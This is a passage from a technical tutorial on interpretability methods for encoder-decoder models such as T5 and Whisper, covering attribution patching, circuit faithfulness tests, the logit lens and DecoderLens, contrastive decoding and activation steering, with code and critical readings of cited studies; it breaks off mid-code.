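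In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) test hypotheses about whole routes from input to output. They copy every shared part of the graph so that each route has its own copy of the input. The routes that are important under the hypothesis receive the clean input, and the rest receive the corrupted one. On T5, the natural place to split is the encoder output. One can run the encoder on the clean and corrupted sources, then build all cross-attention keys from one result and all values from the other, to test whether the source matters only through what the heads copy.

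Hypotheses that each explain much of a circuit's effect can explain less when combined. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model. The parts about values, queries and keys explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the heads' effect respectively, but the combined account explained only 28%. Adding paths through heads that attend to their own token raised this to 49%.

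### Scoring every edge with gradients

Patching all 18,049 edges takes 18,049 runs for each pair of sources. Attribution patching estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. If $u$ and $u'$ are a component's clean and corrupted outputs and $M$ is the metric, the predicted effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

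$$(u' - u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

with the gradient taken in the clean run. The metric should be a logit difference. KL divergence from the clean prediction has its minimum, zero, in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and so is every score.

In T5, every decoder layer reads the same encoder output, so the gradient at source position $j$ is a sum over all of them:

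$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial e_j} = \sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{heads}} \left( W_K^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial k_j} + W_V^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial v_j} \right)$$

PyTorch sums these 96 terms automatically, so a gradient hook on the encoder output gives only the total. The total is enough to score an encoder component as a whole, but terms of opposite sign can cancel. If corrupting a component lowers the metric by 2.0 through the values in layer 1 and raises it by 1.9 through the keys in layer 4, its total score is −0.1, even though both edges matter.

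Scoring the edges separately requires gradients from the keys and values. In this code, `delta` holds the corrupted outputs of the source embedding and the 54 encoder components minus their clean outputs, with shape 55 × 10 × 512. `rms` holds the final normalization's divisors from the clean run.

```python
cross = [b.layer[1].EncDecAttention for b in hf.decoder.block]
saved = {}
handles = [getattr(m, s).register_forward_hook(
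               lambda mod, args, out, key=(i, s): saved.update({key: out}))
           for i, m in enumerate(cross) for s in "kv"]

logits = hf(input_ids=clean, decoder_input_ids=decoder_input).logits
metric = logits[0, -1, right] - logits[0, -1, wrong]
grads = torch.autograd.grad(metric, list(saved.values()))
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()

scale = hf.encoder.final_layer_norm.weight / rms
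scores = {}
for (i, s), g in zip(saved, grads):
    change = (delta * scale) @ getattr(cross[i], s).weight.T
    scores[i, s] = (change * g).unflatten(-1, (8, 64)).sum(dim=(1, 3))
```

The result is twelve 55 × 8 arrays, with one score for each of the 5,280 edges between the stacks. The code holds the normalization's divisor fixed, so it ignores the small effect a component has by changing the encoder vector's length. To score edges within the encoder, the gradient has to continue into the encoder, which a precomputed `encoder_outputs` would prevent.

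Cancellation also causes errors in scores for whole components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make an important component look irrelevant. They address this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute scores. In T5, blocking one decoder layer's cross-attention at a time would apply the same remedy to encoder components.

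### Why keys get the wrong score

A key affects the output only through the softmax. If everything else stays fixed, a token's attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score, and the sigmoid is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues found that many of the important components that attribution patching missed were keys and queries affected by this flatness.

Suppose a cross-attention head gives "good" a weight of 0.998 in the clean run, because the token's score is 6 above the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' scores. The corrupted key lowers the score for "good" by 8.

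| Method | Change in the weight on "good" |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | −0.878 |
| Gradient in the clean run | −0.020 |
| Gradient in the corrupted run | −0.840 |
| Average of five gradients between the runs | −0.779 |

The usual estimate is about 44 times too small. The gradient in the corrupted run is more accurate here only because the weight in that run, 0.12, is on the steep part of the curve. If the score had fallen by 12, the curve would have been flat at both ends. Low weights cause the same problem. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6.2 for a weight of 0.002. Cross-attention may be especially prone to this error if an end token takes most of the weight, as in NLLB-200, and leaves little for the words.

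Kramár and colleagues avoid the flat region by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for what follows it. For the cross-attention key at source position $j$, the corrected score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a^{(j)}(t,i) - a(t,i)\big)\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a(t,i)}$$

where $a^{(j)}$ is the attention pattern after replacing only key $j$. The sum runs over every target position, because all of them use the same key and cross-attention has no causal mask. For all keys and queries together, the correction costs less than two extra forward passes.

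Averaging several gradients is the other common remedy. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, blends the clean and corrupted input embeddings in five steps and averages the gradients. In T5, only the source embeddings need blending, since both runs have the same target prefix. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from single gradients. *EAP-GP* (2025) proposes a different path between the inputs and reports better circuits than EAP-IG on GPT-2. However, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found the reverse on both of its tasks, so EAP-IG is the safer choice for a first port.

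Saturation can also make exact patching miss edges. Suppose the drop of 8 came from eight encoder heads that each lower the score by 1. Corrupting any one of those edges changes the weight by only 0.004, but corrupting all eight changes it by 0.878. A search that tests edges one at a time would discard them all. Patching the whole key first shows whether the edges into it have a combined effect.

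### How large the remaining errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to the network after the patched component. They estimate this error with a second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Computing the term takes two backward passes and doesn't require building $H$. A refined version divides the patch into five smaller steps. The errors below are for the five components with the largest true effects and are given as percentages of the range of true effects.

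| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on some tasks but leaves most of the error in factual recall, and on Pythia-410M a single correction made the estimates worse because the patch was too large. Zhang and Wang also divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, flagging components with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large.

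The softmax correction is still useful despite this finding. Zhang and Wang tested whole heads and MLP neurons, not keys, and a key's effect on the network passes through the softmax first. Their finding is a reason for particular caution with encoder components, since the effect of an early encoder head passes through the rest of the encoder and the entire decoder. But all their models are decoder-only, so the size of the error in T5 is unknown.

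The correction also assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, but the original T5 uses ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. The second-order term therefore misses the effect of neurons that switch on or off during the patch. The five-step version recovers part of this effect because it recalculates the gradient along the way. T5 v1.1 and Flan-T5 use GELU, so they don't have this problem.

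Attribution scores are best used to choose which edges to test with exact patching. When Syed and colleagues tested a small language model on completing the documentation of Python functions, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, even though ranking edges by score recovered known circuits well. They recommend running a slower search with real patches on the edges kept after ranking.

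### Direct logit attribution stops at cross-attention

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output adds to a logit without passing through any later component. In T5, the decoder's final vector is the sum of 103 outputs: the target embedding, 48 self-attention heads, 48 cross-attention heads and six MLPs. With the final normalization's divisor $\sigma_t$ held at its value in that run, the direct contribution of output $c_t$ to the logit difference is $g_t \cdot c_t$, where

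$$g_t = \frac{w \odot (E_{\text{right}} - E_{\text{wrong}})}{\sqrt{d}\;\sigma_t}$$

and $E_{\text{right}}$ and $E_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two tokens' rows of the output matrix. The 103 contributions add up exactly to the logit difference.

An encoder component has no such contribution, for the same reason that the logit lens doesn't suit the encoder. What a researcher can do is divide up a cross-attention head's direct contribution among the encoder components that supplied its values. For encoder output $u_j$ at source position $j$, the share is

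$$a(t,j)\; g_t^\top W_O W_V\, \frac{w_e \odot u_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $w_e$ and $\sigma_j$ belong to the encoder's final normalization. Over all 55 encoder outputs and ten source positions, the shares add up to the head's direct contribution. They leave out the encoder's influence on the keys, and everything the head does through later decoder layers.

### Composition between an encoder head and a cross-attention head

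Composition scores ask the same kind of question of the weights alone. Each encoder head has two scores with each cross-attention head, one for values and one for keys. With $A = W_O W_V$ for the encoder head, and the other matrices from the cross-attention head, they are

$$C_V = \frac{\lVert W_O W_V D A \rVert}{\lVert W_O W_V D \rVert\, \lVert A \rVert} \qquad C_K = \frac{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K D A \rVert}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K D \rVert\, \lVert A \rVert}$$

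Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the encoder's final normalization weights, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Folding the decoder's normalization weights into $W_Q$ makes the key score more accurate. T5-small has 48 encoder heads and 48 cross-attention heads, so there are 4,608 scores. Two matrices with unrelated orientations score about $1/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.044, so a score near 0.044 is not evidence of composition.

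A high score shows that one head could read from the other, not that it does so on a given text. For a particular run, the attention score itself splits into parts. T5 has no biases in its linear layers and no position bias in cross-attention, so with the normalization divisors fixed,

$$s(t,j) = \sum_{c}\sum_{u} (W_Q\, \tilde{c}_t) \cdot (W_K\, \tilde{u}_j)$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ and $\tilde{u}_j$ are the normalized outputs of the decoder and encoder components. Cross-attention in decoder layer 3 has 60 earlier decoder outputs and 55 encoder outputs, which makes 3,300 terms.

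Before comparing the terms, a researcher needs to subtract each component's average term over source positions. Adding the same amount to every source position's score leaves the softmax unchanged, so without this adjustment a component can have a large term but no effect on where the head attends.

### A worked case: document retrieval in T5-large

Reusch and Belinkov (2025) carried out the most complete analysis of this kind in *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*. They trained T5-large for generative retrieval, in which the model reads a search query and outputs the identifier of a relevant document. Each document has its own token in the vocabulary. The decoder receives only the start token and produces its answer in one step. They used training data from Natural Questions, in versions with 10,000, 100,000 and about 320,000 documents, and from TriviaQA.

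The analysis is simpler because the decoder has only one position. Self-attention has a single token to attend to, so it reduces to a linear function of that token's vector. For the same reason, any mask or position-bias bugs in TransformerLens's older T5 class would not affect the study.

**Swapping the encoder.** To find out where the model stores its knowledge of the documents, Reusch and Belinkov trained four more models on the 10,000-document set, leaving a different ten documents out of each. They then joined each new encoder to the full model's decoder and entered queries about the omitted documents. The combined models ranked 31 of the 40 omitted documents first. With the original T5-large encoder, which had no retrieval training, most documents that the full model had ranked first stayed there, although the average rank worsened to 21.7.

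This is good evidence that the encoder doesn't need to have learned the documents' contents. It is weaker evidence about the nine failures, because an encoder and decoder trained separately may work badly together for other reasons. Swapping in an encoder from a second model trained on all the documents would show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

**Patching the decoder.** Reusch and Belinkov divided the 24 decoder layers into three stages by comparing the size of each component's output with the change in the residual stream. MLPs contribute most in layers 0–6, cross-attention in layers 7–17, and MLPs again in layers 18–23. Patching one component in one layer had no visible effect, which they attribute to redundancy, so they patched all layers of a stage together. The table gives the percentage of previously correct queries for which a correct document no longer ranked first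 after they replaced the component's output with its average over correct queries. Each cell lists results for 10,000 documents, 320,000 documents and TriviaQA.

| Component | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–17 | Layers 18–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 0 / 2 / 15 | 2 / 5 / 17 | 6 / 12 / 21 |
| Cross-attention | 5 / 16 / 18 | 20 / 53 / 54 | 43 / 51 / 71 |
| MLPs | 1 / 3 / 15 | 6 / 17 / 18 | 48 / 71 / 62 |

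Setting the early MLPs to zero in the 10,000-document model caused a loss of 93% instead of 1%. These MLPs therefore supply something the model needs that is the same for every query. Reusch and Belinkov call layers 0–6 the priming stage. Part of this result is inevitable, because the decoder always starts from the same token and its activations are identical for all queries until cross-attention introduces a difference. In translation, the target prefix varies, so early decoder layers also have to process that variation.

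The early cross-attention layers are mostly dispensable, which doesn't follow from the architecture. The need for later cross-attention is less surprising, since the query can reach the decoder only that way. Reusch and Belinkov call layers 7–17 the bridging stage because cross-attention is most active there. But replacing cross-attention in layers 18–23 did more damage in two of the three models, even though that stage has only six layers, so the transfer of information from encoder to decoder continues to the end.

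The 48–71% losses show that the late MLPs depend on the query. Replacing their outputs with those of the original T5-large caused even larger losses, 74–93%, so retrieval training changed these MLPs substantially. This supports the view that layers 18–23, the interaction stage, hold much of the knowledge about documents. Query and document information may also meet earlier, because replacing the MLPs in layers 7–17 still lost 17–18% of queries in the two larger tests.

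**What triggers cross-attention.** Reusch and Belinkov also conclude that the early MLPs activate the later cross-attention heads. Their evidence is the dot product between each earlier component's contribution to the query and the key with the highest score. The dot product doesn't involve an intervention, and it includes contributions that raise every source position's score equally. Swapping the early MLPs' outputs between search queries wouldn't test the conclusion, because those outputs hardly differ. A better test would remove the outputs only from the cross-attention queries.

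The evidence on what cross-attention passes to the MLPs is also observational. Under the logit lens, cross-attention outputs resemble words related to the search query, such as "soccer" and "NFL" for a question about football, and almost never document identifiers. When Reusch and Belinkov computed the logits from the MLP outputs alone, 67% of the documents kept first place and the rest stayed in the top ten. When they used the cross-attention outputs alone, every document fell below rank 100. Direct logit attribution would therefore attribute almost none of the retrieval to cross-attention, although patching shows that retrieval depends on it.

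The study's printed logit-lens formula applies a ReLU and multiplies by $\sqrt{d}$, but T5 applies its final normalization and divides by $\sqrt{d}$. A replication should not copy the printed formula, and the ReLU in particular could change the rankings.

Finally, Reusch and Belinkov removed all decoder self-attention and the cross-attention in layers 0–6, and fixed the MLP outputs in layers 0–17 at their averages. This left 23 of the decoder's 72 components active. On test queries, the reduced models ranked a relevant document first 78–94% as often as the originals, with the best result from the 10,000-document model. But the encoder was left intact, so 71 of the whole model's 120 attention and MLP layers were still active.

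This is the study's strongest evidence, because it comes from testing all the removals together on queries that weren't used to choose them. But it shows only that a set of layers is sufficient. It doesn't identify a circuit of heads and edges, and the study doesn't compare the set with other sets of 23 components.

### Testing whether a circuit is faithful

A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Hanna and colleagues test this by running the model on clean inputs while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. The score is the same recovery fraction as in activation patching. They look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and score at least 85%, which would be about 180 to 360 edges in T5-small. Agreement with a previously published circuit can't replace this test, because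 two circuits can share most of their nodes and still differ in faithfulness.

Some results on a two-stack graph are known in advance, so they make good tests of the code. A circuit that keeps every edge must score 1. If both runs share a target prefix, a circuit with none of the 5,280 edges between the stacks must score 0, whatever else it contains. Code that prunes unconnected nodes must treat both the source and target embeddings as starting points.

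A shared prefix also hides part of the circuit. The target embeddings and the eight self-attention heads in decoder layer 0 have the same outputs in both runs, so all 1,599 edges that leave them score exactly zero. The search will discard these edges, and the circuit will still look faithful because corrupting them changes nothing. A second experiment, in which the target prefix differs between the two runs, is needed to find which of these edges the model uses.

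The circuit with the higher faithfulness score may not be the better one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size by their faithfulness scores and by how well they reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the answers less well in 13–24% of pairs. These comparisons used activations from other prompts as replacements. In a separate test with edited versions of a known circuit for comparing years, using zeros as replacements raised the error rate from 4% to 53%. They argue that replacing the rest of the model changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well because it suits the replacements.

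Researchers should therefore test a claimed T5 circuit by replacing activations with those from matched corrupted source inputs instead of zeros, and on prompts that the search didn't use. They should report how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, alongside the recovery fraction. Random circuits of the same size, with the same number of edges between the encoder and decoder, show how much of the score any such circuit would get. Corrupting only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model clean shows whether the model can reach the same answer by another route.

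## Reading and steering intermediate layers

Besides patching activations, researchers can read them with a lens, which turns an activation into words that show roughly what the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. They can also steer the model by adding a vector to an intermediate layer, which changes what the model writes. In an encoder-decoder model, both methods depend on whether the layer is in the encoder or the decoder.

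### The logit lens works only in the decoder

The logit lens has to repeat the steps that the model applies to its last decoder vector. In the original T5, these are the final normalization, the output scaling and the output matrix:

```python
scale = hf.config.d_model ** -0.5      # use 1.0 for T5 v1.1 and Flan-T5

def logit_lens(x):                     # decoder residual stream
    return hf.lm_head(hf.decoder.final_layer_norm(x) * scale)
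```

This function must reproduce the model's logits when applied to the output of the last decoder block. Leaving out the normalization can change which token ranks highest, because its learned weights scale some directions more than others.

BART's decoder layers already normalize their outputs, each with its own weights, so there is no shared final normalization to apply. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens mainly suits models that normalize the input to each sublayer, as T5 does.

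Glazer and colleagues applied the lens to Whisper's 32-layer decoder on 100 recordings in each of six languages. The probability of the token Whisper eventually output stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply. They also looked for the layer from which the top token matches the final output and continues to match it in every later layer. Their printed formula doesn't require the match to continue, so it would count a chance match in an early layer. Searching backwards from the last layer avoids this.

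The logit lens can also fail on decoder-only models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens reduces such errors by training a small correction for each layer.

The logit lens doesn't suit the encoder because the output layer never takes encoder vectors as input. The original T5 can hide this problem because its encoder starts from rows of the same matrix that the output layer uses. A lens on the earliest layers may therefore return the source words, which looks sensible but shows only that the vectors still resemble their starting values.

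### How DecoderLens reads the encoder

DecoderLens uses the whole decoder to read an encoder layer:

1. Run the encoder and save the residual stream after the chosen layer.
2. Apply the encoder's final normalization to it.
3. Give the result to the unchanged decoder in place of the encoder output.
4. Generate text as usual.

The method needs no training. In this version, the encoder runs normally, but a hook gives its final normalization the saved vectors:

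```python
@torch.no_grad()
def decoder_lens(src, mask, layer):    # 0 means the source embeddings
    saved = {}

    def save(module, args):
        saved["x"] = args[0].clone()

    def swap(module, args):
        return (saved["x"],)

    blocks, norm = hf.encoder.block, hf.encoder.final_layer_norm
    site = blocks[layer] if layer < len(blocks) else norm
    handles = [site.register_forward_pre_hook(save),
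               norm.register_forward_pre_hook(swap)]
    out = hf.generate(src, attention_mask=mask, do_sample=False,
                      num_beams=1, max_new_tokens=40)
    for handle in handles:
        handle.remove()
    return out
```

For T5-small, `layer=6` must give the model's normal output. The normalization is essential. Glazer and colleagues found that Whisper's decoder struggled to produce grammatical text without it. *Diffusion Lens* (2024), which uses an image generator to read a text encoder's layers, also found it crucial.

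The experiments in *DecoderLens* covered four tasks:

| Model | Task | Results by encoder layer |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 large, XL and XXL, 24 layers | Name the capitals of 193 countries | An intermediate layer beat the last one with capitalized prompts, but the last layer was best with lowercase prompts |
| A small model trained on logic, 6 layers | Find values that make a formula true | The first two layers did no better than chance, and layer 3 solved simple formulas |
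| NLLB-200, 600M version, 12 layers | Translate 1,012 sentences | Quality rose quickly about halfway up, except when translating into Xhosa and Zulu |
| Whisper base, small and medium, 6 to 24 layers | Transcribe and translate speech in nine languages | Transcription became possible in earlier layers than translation |

For Colombia, layer 12 of Flan-T5-XL produced a sentence correctly naming Bogotá, layer 19 produced "Buenos Aires", and the last layer produced "bogota". The researchers conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in intermediate layers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the decoder has 24 layers of its own and could retrieve the capital from the country's name. The result also depends on capitalization. The tokenizer splits 188 of the 193 country names in lowercase but only 87 when capitalized, so the encoder may need more layers to combine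 the pieces of the lowercase names.

The logic model gives clearer results. One formula requires exactly one of "not $a$" and "not $d$" to be true. Layer 3 makes both variables false, which satisfies each part separately but not the whole formula. Layer 4 corrects this by changing $d$ to true. For 87% of formulas of this kind, layer 3 solved at least one part separately in this way. This suggests that the encoder handles each variable by itself before combining them.

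### Separating the encoder's information from the decoder's habits

The main objection to DecoderLens is that the decoder was trained to process only the encoder's final output. Given intermediate-layer outputs, it may produce fluent text that reflects its training more than the source.

The logic model's decoder still writes variables and values in the right order when it receives random noise, so the format comes from the decoder. When Glazer and colleagues gave Whisper large-v3 a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", decoding layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." They also tested Qwen2-Audio, in which a Whisper encoder feeds a decoder-only language model. The lens outputs for 390 of 400 recordings included the sentence "Kids are talking by the door".

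Habit can't explain all the correct answers, though. The logic model has 242 possible answers in the right format, because each of five variables can be true, false or absent, and at least one must be present. On average, 29% of these answers satisfy a given formula. The embeddings and first two layers score below 29%, while layers 3 and 4 score well above it. Since the decoder is the same throughout, the improvement must come from the encoder vectors. Similarly, NLLB could hardly guess the name "Siminoff" without the source, and in one example the name first appears at layer 5.

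A correct detail in the decoder's output is good evidence that the layer contains information the decoder can use. A wrong or empty output is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, because the layer may hold it in a form the decoder can't read. *DecoderLens* calls this problem representational drift. In Whisper large-v3, most layers up to 22 gave empty text or punctuation, but simple classifiers trained on layers 18 to 21 could distinguish several pairs of word categories, such as fruits and clothing.

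The layer at which readable text appears also varies between versions of Whisper. In the published example for Whisper medium, layer 15 of 24 gives a nearly correct transcript. In large-v3, about 60% of the samples fell into repetition loops in the later layers, and fluent, correct transcripts returned only in the last two of 32. These depths don't directly show where the encoder finishes recognizing speech.

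These controls would help separate the two stacks' contributions:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Give the decoder the same layer's vectors from an unrelated source, and score the output against the original answer | How often the decoder is right by habit |
| Give it noise with the layer's mean and covariance | How much format and fluency the decoder supplies |
| Use layer 0, the source embeddings | What the decoder can do without any encoder layers |
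| Change one source word, then patch only its vector at the chosen layer | Whether the output follows the information at that position |
| Train a linear map from the layer to the encoder output on other text, then repeat the test | Whether an earlier failure came from the form of the vectors |

In T5, the layer-0 control gives the decoder an unordered set of words, because neither the embeddings nor cross-attention contain position information. If the decoder can still name the capital, a correct answer from layer 12 is no evidence that the encoder retrieved the capital.

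*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for methods in which one language model describes another's activations. On some tasks, the describing model could work out everything in the descriptions from the original input alone.

Scoring one chosen token under teacher forcing is also better than judging freely generated text, because in free generation the decoder's output depends on its own earlier words as well as the encoder layer. For the Colombia example, a researcher could fix the prefix and compare the logits for the first tokens of "Bogotá" and "Quito", after checking that these tokens differ.

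### Contrastive decoding on FLAN-T5

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) uses the logit lens to change the model's output. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. If $q_N$ is the last layer's distribution and $q_M$ the earlier layer's, the score for token $w$ is

$$\log q_N(w) - \log q_M(w)$$

DoLa excludes tokens to which the last layer assigns low probability. At each step, it picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. The method improved the truthfulness of Llama models, which are decoder-only.

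Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, applied DoLa to FLAN-T5's decoder. Their main test was MemoTrap, which asks a model to end a well-known saying with an unexpected word. For example, the model has to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder". The first version of the study used 837 such prompts, and DoLa lowered accuracy at every size:

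| FLAN-T5 model | Ordinary decoding | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 67.9% | 49.0% |
| Base | 44.8% | 11.5% |
| Large | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| XL | 87.3% | 81.5% |

On IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, DoLa helped all four models include required keywords but made them worse at starting or ending with required text.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues followed individual tokens through the decoder of FLAN-T5-Large. For a prompt that required the word "lacking" somewhere in the answer, the word's rank at one position was 192 at layer 2, 5,585 at layer 8, 108 at layer 20 and 5 at the last layer. In most of the middle layers, the top predictions were blanks and words such as "in" and "the". The revised version of the study describes these predictions as highly volatile and attributes the shifts to cross-attention. Applying the logit lens just before and after each cross-attention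 layer would test this, because T5 adds that layer's output directly to the residual stream.

Volatility is a problem for DoLa because a tiny difference between two words' probabilities in an earlier layer can decide which one it chooses, even when that layer favours neither. In a made-up example, the last layer gives "heavy" a probability of 0.5 and "fonder" 0.3, while the earlier layer gives them 0.002 and 0.001. The ratios are 250 and 300, so DoLa chooses "fonder". If the earlier layer's two probabilities were swapped, the ratios would be 500 and 150, and DoLa would choose "heavy".

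The printed numbers for the "lacking" example also need checking. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, DoLa's measure of how much two distributions differ, has a maximum of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The study reports 0.0016 between layer 2 and the last layer, so at most about 6% of the probability would have to move to make the two distributions match. That is surprising for layers with such different rankings, unless both distributions are nearly flat. Logits that are too small would flatten them, so a replication should first confirm the normalization and scaling with the last-layer test.

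DoLa's poor results may have little to do with T5's architecture. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested DoLa and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. Attributing the poor results to cross-attention would require comparing T5, on the same prompts, with decoder-only models of similar size and training.

### Steering FLAN-T5 past the familiar ending

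The revised study replaces contrastive decoding with steering. Sun and colleagues used gradients to find what they call an "instruction-compliance" direction and added it to the decoder's middle layers. Accuracy on MemoTrap rose from 52% to 99.7%.

The gradient of an answer's score with respect to a decoder vector gives the direction that raises the score fastest. When the vector is moved in that direction, later layers can build on the change, whereas DoLa only reweights tokens after the model has finished. The result is strong evidence that an intervention in the middle of the decoder can control which ending FLAN-T5 selects.

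A score near 100% is weaker evidence that the direction represents following instructions. The correct answer in this kind of test is always the unfamiliar ending, so a direction that represented avoiding the familiar ending could also score that high. Asking for the usual ending would separate the two explanations. Given "Absence makes the heart grow", a model that had become better at following instructions would answer "fonder", while one that only avoided familiar endings would still answer "heavy".

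**Baselines.** The first version's scoring counted unusable answers as wrong, so an accuracy of 52% does not necessarily mean the model was guessing between two options. The original T5-Base scored 0% because its text was unintelligible. Steering could therefore raise accuracy somewhat just by making the model answer in an accepted form, so a replication should report unusable answers separately.

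The measured gain from steering also depends on the model and decoding method. FLAN-T5-XL scored 87.3% without steering, which leaves far less room for improvement. FLAN-T5-Large scored 52.2% with DoLa but 58.2% without it. The gain should be measured against ordinary decoding on the same prompts, with a better-worded prompt and a random vector of equal length as further baselines. The prompts used to find the direction must be separate from those used to test it.

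Accuracy on MemoTrap alone doesn't show whether the method would work on other tasks. Each MemoTrap prompt has two candidate endings and one known answer, while most instructions allow many good responses. Testing the same vector on IFEval, without recalculating it, would show whether it helps with other instructions, and running it on ordinary questions would show what it damages.

### Adding a vector to the encoder or the decoder

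*Activation adding experiments with FLAN-T5*, from a 2023 research programme, tried a simpler form of steering. The experiments saved one input's activations after an encoder block, then added them once at the same block while the model processed another input. They used an 80-million-parameter model fine-tuned to list recipe ingredients and a 250-million-parameter model fine-tuned to describe feelings.

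Adding "Breaking a leg" to "Winning a poetry competition" at equal strength produced a description of pain, surprise and triumph over a challenge. Later encoder blocks seemed to combine ideas better than earlier ones, and additions in the decoder often caused grammatical errors. These observations come from selected examples that were not scored. The comparison between encoder and decoder may also be unfair. The encoder inputs began with the same question, so many of their positions matched, but the same position in two answers can hold unrelated words.

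At ten times the strength, the output often became the answer to the added input alone. T5's normalization explains this. Let $x$ be the original stream, $y$ the added activation and $\alpha$ its strength. The later encoder layers add outputs $f_c$ whose size stays limited, because those layers read normalized vectors. As $\alpha$ grows, the encoder output approaches

$$\text{RMSNorm}\Big(x + \alpha y + \sum_c f_c\Big) \;\to\; \text{RMSNorm}(y)$$

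This is exactly what DecoderLens would give the decoder for the added input at that layer. A very strong addition therefore replaces the source instead of mixing with it.

**What the encoder vector does.** Every decoder layer reads the encoder output at every step, so a vector added in the encoder affects the whole translation. The effect is easy to calculate if the same vector $u$ goes into the encoder output at every source position, after the final normalization. Each key changes by $W_K u$, which raises or lowers all of a query's scores equally, so the softmax doesn't change. Each value changes by $W_V u$. Since the attention weights add up to one, a head that receives the same query now returns

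$$\text{out}_t + W_O W_V u$$

The addition is equivalent to adding a fixed vector to the output of each cross-attention layer at every target position. It doesn't directly change where each head attends. To make a head attend to different source words, the researcher has to change only some source positions. T5Gemma 2 is an exception, because its merged attention also includes target positions, whose scores don't change.

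Whisper often invents text for recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues tried to prevent this by steering the encoder at every position (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). They tuned the method on one set of non-speech recordings and tested it on 26,963 others. Adding the difference between average activations to the last encoder layer of large-v3 lowered the hallucination rate only from 86.9% to 82.4%.

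A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, worked better. Changing ten features in the last layer lowered the rate to 29.0%. Word errors on clean English speech rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%, but character errors on one Chinese test set rose from 9.3% to 42.9%. The SAE itself may cause some of this increase, because passing activations through it without steering also increased errors.

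The SAE's output is a linear function of its features, so adding fixed amounts to ten features is the same as adding one fixed vector to the reconstructed activation. Adding that vector to the original activation would test whether the reconstruction is necessary.

Aparin and colleagues count a hallucination when Whisper's own confidence filters treat a non-speech recording as speech. A model that no longer transcribes speech correctly can still score well on this measure. Steering the first encoder layer of Whisper small cut the hallucination rate to 0.9%, but the word error rate on clean speech reached 124%.

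Decoder steering works for some properties of the output. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed the alphabet that Whisper writes in by adding a vector to the newest token in every decoder layer. They tuned the strength on separate validation data. In Whisper tiny, steering substantially increased the use of Cyrillic for Serbian, while the prompting baseline barely increased it. Their printed formula subtracts the target alphabet's average from the source alphabet's. Adding the result with a positive strength would push the output toward the source alphabet, so a replication should reverse the subtraction.

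It seems reasonable to try the encoder for properties of the input, such as whether a recording contains speech, and the decoder for properties of the output text, such as its alphabet. But the evidence doesn't establish a general rule. Aparin and colleagues also cite a method that reduces hallucinations in Whisper by switching off decoder heads. In *SALSA* (2026), steering Qwen2-Audio's speech encoder worked better than steering its language model, but Qwen2-Audio has no cross-attention.

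### Steering during cached generation

These hooks change the stream as it enters a block:

```python
def steer_source(v):
    def hook(module, args):
        return (args[0] + v,) + args[1:]
    return hook

def steer_target(v, first, last):        # the start token is position 0
    seen = 0
    def hook(module, args):
        nonlocal seen
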